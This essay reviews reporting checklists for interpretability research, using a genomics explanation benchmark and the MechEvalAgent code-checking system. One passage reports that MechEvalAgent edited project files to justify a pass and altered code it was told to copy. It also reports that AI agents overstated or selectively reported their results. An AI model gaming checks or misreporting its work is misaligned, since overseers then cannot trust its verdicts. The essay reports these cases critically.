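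Researchers who don't run a user study usually report an automatic score instead, but neither Colin and colleagues nor Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that such scores predicted how well explanations would work for people. Researchers can help readers judge whether a result will transfer by reporting how accurate people are alone, how accurate the model is alone, and how many of the model's mistakes people spot without help. A hospital could then measure all three on its own cases to judge whether the result is likely to apply there.

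## What does a complete report look like, side by side?

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an explanation method needs to see all the evidence for it together. If one paper tests whether the explanations are faithful and another tests whether they help doctors, each with a different model, nobody can tell whether the explanations that helped were also faithful. In 2026, four groups of researchers published checklists of what an interpretability paper should contain. No single checklist covers every kind of evidence described so far, but two of them together do.

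### Four checklists compared

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for five things: a precise definition of what the paper explains, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to do six things: define a goal, identify an audience, propose actions, try those actions, use realistic settings, and judge success by measures such as whether the method beats prompting or fine-tuning.

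Zhou and colleagues wrote seven guidelines for genomics and sorted them by how much effort they take. Lan and colleagues wrote tables for auditing mechanistic interpretability papers. The tables pair each common pitfall with a test that would expose it.

| Should a paper report this? | Moshkovitz and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
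| Task | Yes | Yes | No | Target behaviour only |
| Audience | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OOD results | No | Partly: other models and settings | Partly: different kinds of sequence | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | No | Yes | No: agreement between methods instead | Yes |
| Null models | Only as an example | No | Partly: random scores and shuffled sequences | Yes |
| User outcomes | Yes | Yes | No: laboratory experiments instead | No |
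| Failures | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Moshkovitz and Orgad, with their colleagues, worry mainly about explanations that nobody uses, while the other two groups worry mainly about false ones. A researcher who followed both the five points and the audit tables would cover all eight rows. She should also include the comparison with prompting and fine-tuning from Orgad and colleagues, because a method can pass every other test and still do worse than a simpler one.

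The checklists also differ in precision. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on null baselines and checking that its results get worse, but they don't say how many baselines to use or how much worse the results should be. They acknowledge that their guidelines are still high-level. Zhou and colleagues want at least three explanation methods of different types, a measure of how much the methods agree, and the mean, standard deviation and percentiles of every score across all test samples. They also want researchers to choose their criteria before looking at any explanations.

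Following a whole list may be difficult. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper meets all five of their points, but they cite separate papers to show that each is achievable. Zhou and colleagues ran their own benchmark alongside their guidelines, so we can see how much of a complete report they filled in.

### Five proteins, three models and five methods

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each recognises a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. Zhou and colleagues trained three networks, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, to predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA. They used about 289,000 sequences for training and about 11,500 for testing, with all the test sequences taken from a chromosome excluded from training. They took the true binding sites from a database of experimental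 results, so they had correct answers to check explanations against, which most interpretability researchers lack.

The researchers chose the five proteins to test different things. CTCF and MAX have long, clear motifs, which they expected any valid method to find. GATA1's motif is only about six letters long and often varies. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network might predict binding from the mix of letters without recognising the motif.

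The five explanation methods were DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LIME, in silico mutagenesis and the categorical Jacobian. In silico mutagenesis changes the letters one at a time and records how the prediction changes. The categorical Jacobian measures how changes at one position affect the model's predictions at the others.

To score a method against the answer key, the researchers found the window of the sequence with the highest total importance, made it as long as the true motif, and calculated how much of the two overlapped. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a complete miss. These are some of the results, with the last two columns for Nucleotide Transformer v3:

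| Protein | Accuracy, Nucleotide Transformer v3 | Accuracy, HyenaDNA | Deletion area (lower is better) | Median overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95.0% | 91.6% | Depends on the method | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 94.1% | 91.5% | Depends on the method | 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| MAX | 88.5% | 87.6% | Depends on the method | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2% | 79.0% | Near 1 for every method | Near 0 |
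| TBP | 85.3% | 79.7% | Near 1 for every method | Near 0 |

The network was almost as accurate for GATA1 as for CTCF, but the explanations were much worse at finding GATA1's binding sites. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden this difference. The result for MAX is also surprising, because the researchers had chosen it as an easy case. They don't discuss whether it was harder than they thought or the methods failed an easy test.

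The methods agreed only weakly. The highest mean rank correlation between any two was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian. However, a rank correlation covers every letter in the sequence, and most letters probably have little effect on the prediction.

Comparing only the 20 most important positions avoids this problem. Of all the pairs of methods, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 positions, or roughly two-thirds. Zhou and colleagues misread the index when they conclude that the methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions.

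In the deletion test, the researchers replaced letters with "N", the symbol for an unknown letter. In silico mutagenesis lowered the predicted probability fastest for CTCF. Integrated gradients did best for most of the proteins, but its scores varied widely. For SP1 and TBP, the probability stayed high under every method until nearly all the letters had been replaced. The insertion results were broadly similar, with integrated gradients usually best and much weaker results for SP1.

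### One result with two possible causes

Zhou and colleagues take the results for SP1 and TBP as evidence that none of the methods reliably identifies what drives the predictions. They may be right, but if the network predicts SP1 binding from the overall share of G and C, no small group of letters is decisive. Even a perfect explanation would then do badly on the deletion test, and it would miss the motif because the network wouldn't be using it.

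The dataset leaves this possibility open, because the researchers matched the non-binding sequences to the binding ones by chromosome and length but don't mention matching the mix of letters. The near-zero overlap could therefore come from bad explanations of a good model, or the explanations could be correctly showing that the model learned a shortcut. The researchers discuss such shortcuts and suspect that the mix of letters confounds the explanations. They could separate the two causes by retraining the network with non-binding sequences that have the same mix of letters as the binding ones. If the overlap then improved, the original network had probably been relying on the shortcut.

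### What the benchmark leaves out

| Part of the report | What Zhou and colleagues give | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task and audience | Finding binding sites, for genomics researchers | A decision that the explanations should improve, such as which sites to test in the laboratory |
| OOD results | A chromosome kept out of training | Sequences from another kind of cell or another experiment |
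| Agreement | Rank correlations and Jaccard indices for every pair of methods | The values that chance would produce |
| Faithfulness | Deletion and insertion scores for all sequences | The same tests with the letters in random order |
| Overlap with known sites | Scores for every protein, model and method | The overlap of a random window and of a window in the middle |
| Stability | Nothing | Repeated explanations and retrained networks |
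| Null models | Nothing | The same methods on networks with random weights |
| User outcomes | Nothing | Whether biologists choose better experiments |
| Failures | Distributions of scores and an example of a failure | The share of sequences with no overlap at all |

The missing random baselines are the most surprising gap, since the researchers' own guidelines require a comparison with random scores. A baseline that always highlights a window in the middle of the sequence could matter even more. Each sequence is centred on the point where the binding signal was strongest, so the motif is probably near the middle, and this baseline might score quite well on CTCF without using the network.

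The paper is also unclear about which sequences produced the overlap scores. The researchers describe the scores as test results, but they also count more than 88,000 sequences with known sites, nearly eight times the size of the whole test set. A reader can't tell how many of the scored sequences the networks had seen during training.

The lack of user outcomes is less serious, because the researchers don't claim that these explanations help anyone. A blank line in a report matters only if the paper's claim depends on it. The evidence supports writing: "In Nucleotide Transformer v3, all five methods had a median overlap above 0.5 with known CTCF sites, and close to zero with known SP1 and TBP sites. We did not compare these figures with random windows or repeat the explanations with new seeds." To support their broader claim, that the explanations fail to reflect how the model reaches its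 decisions, the researchers need the random baselines.

### What can a paper claim when its results are mixed?

Few methods will do well on every line of a report. The claim then has to shrink to fit the lines on which the method succeeded. For highlighted words in the spam filter, the possibilities look like this:

| Results | A claim they support | A claim they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, but no gain for users | "Removing the highlighted words changes the filter's verdict" | "Highlighting helps administrators" |
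| A gain for users, but not faithful | "Administrators made more correct decisions with this display" | "The display shows why the filter blocked the message" |
| Stable, but no better than a null model | "The method gives repeatable output" | "The method shows what the filter learned" |
| Sound only in-distribution | "The highlighting is faithful on English customer mail" | "The highlighting is faithful on new kinds of mail" |

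A faithful explanation that doesn't help administrators may still help a developer, who has a different task and can change the filter. The paper should report that the benefit to developers is untested, and whether administrators accepted more of the filter's mistakes.

In the opposite case, an unfaithful display improves people's decisions, as randomly highlighted words did for hotel reviews. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. An email service could reasonably use such a display as a decision aid, as long as it keeps checking that people's decisions improve. But it should not tell a customer that the highlighted words are the reason her message was blocked. It also has no reason to expect the benefit to continue after it updates the filter.

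If a method is stable but does no better on the real network than on a null model, the researchers have learned something about the method or the data. That can be worth publishing, but the title shouldn't mention what the network has learned.

A method that works only in-distribution is often good enough if the people using it know where it stops working. The email service could show highlighting on English messages and turn it off for French ones, but only if the paper describes both kinds of data and gives a score for each.

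The report should always distinguish "we tested this and it failed" from "we did not test this", because only a failed test is evidence against a claim. If the test hasn't been run, readers have a reason to wait before judging the claim. If a table leaves the cell blank in both cases, a reader will probably assume that nobody ran the test.

### Why a single score would hide all this

In the genomics benchmark, a single number for each method would hide how much its performance varies between proteins, even though readers choosing between ten methods may want one. Suppose a method's average overlap with known sites was 0.6 for CTCF, 0.3 for MAX and GATA1, and 0 for SP1 and TBP, which would be consistent with the reported medians. Its score is 0.24 when averaged over the five proteins, but 0.43 when averaged over all the sequences with known sites, because nearly half of those sequences belong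 to CTCF and fewer than 5 per cent belong to SP1 or TBP. Researchers could honestly publish either average, but a biologist who studies SP1 could not tell from either one that the method is useless to her.

Averaging over different measures is worse. Here are four imaginary methods for explaining the spam filter, with every result converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Faithfulness, English | Faithfulness, French | Stability | Advantage over null models | Benefit to users | Average |
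|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The methods have identical averages but suit different people. A developer looking for faults should choose A, an administrator might prefer B, and nobody with French mail should rely on D. C's other scores mean little, because a filter that had learned nothing would have produced similar ones.

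Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. B wins with 0.67 if benefit to users counts double, but D wins with the same score if faithfulness on English mail does. Whoever sets the weights in effect chooses the winner, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell that different weights would have changed the result.

Lan and colleagues propose software that would estimate how likely a claim is to be valid from the evidence and assumptions behind it. They stress that these estimates would only be suggestions for people to check. But people tend to remember the number, so the software should at least show the weakest piece of evidence beside it.

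### Won't researchers just tick the boxes?

A checklist can make weak work look rigorous. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The study uses activation patching to find the components responsible. An auditor finds that the study defines the behaviour clearly, that its altered prompts read naturally and that its main results can be reproduced on new prompts, so it would pass most checklists.

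It fails because the authors measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditor measures the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had seemed important have almost no effect, or a negative one. The authors did test with an intervention, so a checklist that records only whether they ran one would not have caught the wrong conclusion.

Following a rule too literally can also lead to mistakes. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers stop if their explanation methods strongly disagree, because the explanations are then likely to be unreliable. In their benchmark, the methods' rankings correlated weakly, but all five had a median overlap above 0.5 with the CTCF sites. A researcher who judged disagreement by rank correlation might have stopped on CTCF, the protein for which the explanations worked best.

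Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should help people notice missing steps and should never serve as proof that a study is correct. That is sensible, but a busy reviewer may forget it. Asking for results instead of yes-or-no answers is a better protection. If a checklist asks for the score of every null model, rather than whether null models were used, researchers have to run them and readers can judge how close the scores were.

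### Checking the code instead of the story

Even a detailed answer could be wrong. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system built on Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, that checks a research project by running its code. The system compares the project's plan, code and report, and looks for conclusions that the results don't support. Then, in a fresh session, it tries to reproduce the results from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Finally, it tests whether the findings extend to another model or new data.

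The researchers tried it on 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. More than 90 per cent had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80 per cent had at least one in coherence, which includes whether the conclusions match the results. Since two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, we can't use these rates to estimate how often published papers fail.

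Some of the failures were serious. One AI agent wrote that its results strongly supported a proposed circuit for the John and Mary task, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. A project written by people was missing the code for two sets of experiments it reported.

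Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects by hand, one person per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these (77 per cent) and reported 51 more that the human evaluators had missed. People who checked its work rated its quality above 4.7 out of 5.

The 67 matches are good evidence that the system can find real problems. The 51 extra findings are harder to interpret because the people who rated them helped write the paper. The researchers ran the system three times on each project and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5 per cent of the time, and the runs were independent, this rule would wrongly fail it 14 per cent of the time.

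Bai and colleagues also report that the system agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, but a system that passed every item might have done about as well. The checklist has at least 15 items per project, which makes at least 450 judgements. If each of the 87 failures was one item, a system that passed everything would have agreed with people on at least 81 per cent of those judgements.

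The comparison with weaker versions of the system is more informative. When the system could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average. Part of the drop came because these versions marked too many items as failed, perhaps because they couldn't confirm that anything worked. The result still supports the researchers' main point that an AI reviewer needs to run the code to give reliable answers.

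People remained better at some things. In one project, a human evaluator noticed that a figure presented as a general result came from a single translation task. But in another, a person wrongly criticised an agent for switching models without a reason. The code showed that the agent switched only after the first model had failed to load.

MechEvalAgent also needs supervision. In early tests, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers restricted its file access and tracked every change, which nearly solved the problem, but the agent still occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. A reviewer who uses such a system should check the record of what it ran as well as its verdict.

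This kind of checking is a good remedy for box-ticking when a computer can repeat the experiment. A computer can't repeat a user study, though, and none of the three sets of checks covers whether the explanation suits its audience, so human reviewers would still have to judge those parts of the report.

### Would a complete report cost too much?

A full report needs several explanation methods, repeated runs, null models and a study with users. Zhou and colleagues reply by dividing the work into tiers:

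| Effort | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Low, and mandatory | Use several methods, compare them with random scores, choose numerical measures, and report all cases |
| Moderate | Test faithfulness, and repeat the tests for confident and uncertain predictions and for different kinds of sequence |
| High | Run laboratory experiments on a random sample of cases, registered in advance, and report the failures |

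The tiers divide the work and save money, because a cheap test can show that an expensive one is pointless. If an explanation does no better than random scores, there is no reason to test it in a laboratory. Researchers who can afford only a few experiments tend to test the explanations they believe most. For the final tier, Zhou and colleagues want them to sample from the whole range of scores instead, because otherwise they will learn about the method's successes but not how often it fails.

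These tiers contain no user studies, so researchers who claim to help people need to add one. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a cheaper complement, an automatic score that researchers have first validated on people doing the same task. The studies of images and fraud detection described earlier found no such score. Until someone finds one for their task, researchers must either run a user study or make a smaller claim.

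Checking other people's work also takes time. The human evaluators in the study by Bai and colleagues needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three hours for projects written by people. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and about an hour for the others. Few volunteer reviewers will spend three hours running code, so without an automatic first check, some projects might not be checked at all.

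### Is it too early for standards?

Interpretability researchers still disagree about what an explanation is, and their methods change quickly, so a standard written today might favour methods that turn out to be wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the related objection that many existing methods are so broken that it's not worth building foundations on them. They answer that foundations can be goals and tests that future methods would also have to meet, rather than theorems about today's methods.

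Lan and colleagues similarly argue that tools change but general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last, just as good programming habits have outlasted particular tools. They also think researchers shouldn't wait, because the longer they work without shared standards, the harder their results will be to compare. But they accept that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

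Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate rules about what to disclose from rules about how to do the research. A rule that researchers must say which measure they used, and what they replaced the missing activations with, will still be useful if the preferred measure changes, whereas a rule that everyone must measure the logit difference could be out of date within a few years. MIAME, one of the precedents that Lan and colleagues cite, is a disclosure rule. Published in 2001, it lists the minimum that biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat them.

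Lan and colleagues propose continuous review for rules about method. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and small corrections on a shared platform, where others could comment on a single graph or assumption at any time. Anyone could propose a guideline and link it to the experiments that support it. If a later experiment undermined the guideline, the community could change it without waiting for a new edition. The platform would also track which claims depend on which assumptions, and alert people when an assumption fails.

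This would preserve evidence that is now easy to lose. One of their examples is a comment on a blog post about the circuit for the John and Mary task. In it, a researcher reported retesting the circuit with a stricter method and recovering only a fraction of the original effect. Someone who read only the published paper would not have seen this result.

Continuous review is still a proposal. It depends on users whom Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited, and researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's results. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles listing a person's reviews and replications would help, much as public code helps programmers find jobs. That might work if employers and universities valued such profiles, but nobody has tested it.

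### Who would enforce a checklist?

Some reviewers already ask for part of what the checklists cover. Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers criticised 21.8 per cent of submissions for not being actionable enough.

According to Lan and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act calls for systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output, but the accompanying guidance acknowledges that the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency is enough. Researchers would need to agree on the tests before a regulator could apply this standard.

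Conferences are in a better position to start because they already use checklists for machine-learning papers. Bai and colleagues point out that these cover statistical significance and whether others can reproduce the main results. An interpretability paper would need only a few more questions: how many examples the researchers looked at, how they chose the ones they show, what the null models scored, who the explanation is for, and what those people did differently when they had it. "Not tested" should be an acceptable answer to any of these. Reviewers could then simply check that the abstract doesn't claim anything that depends on a question answered "not tested".
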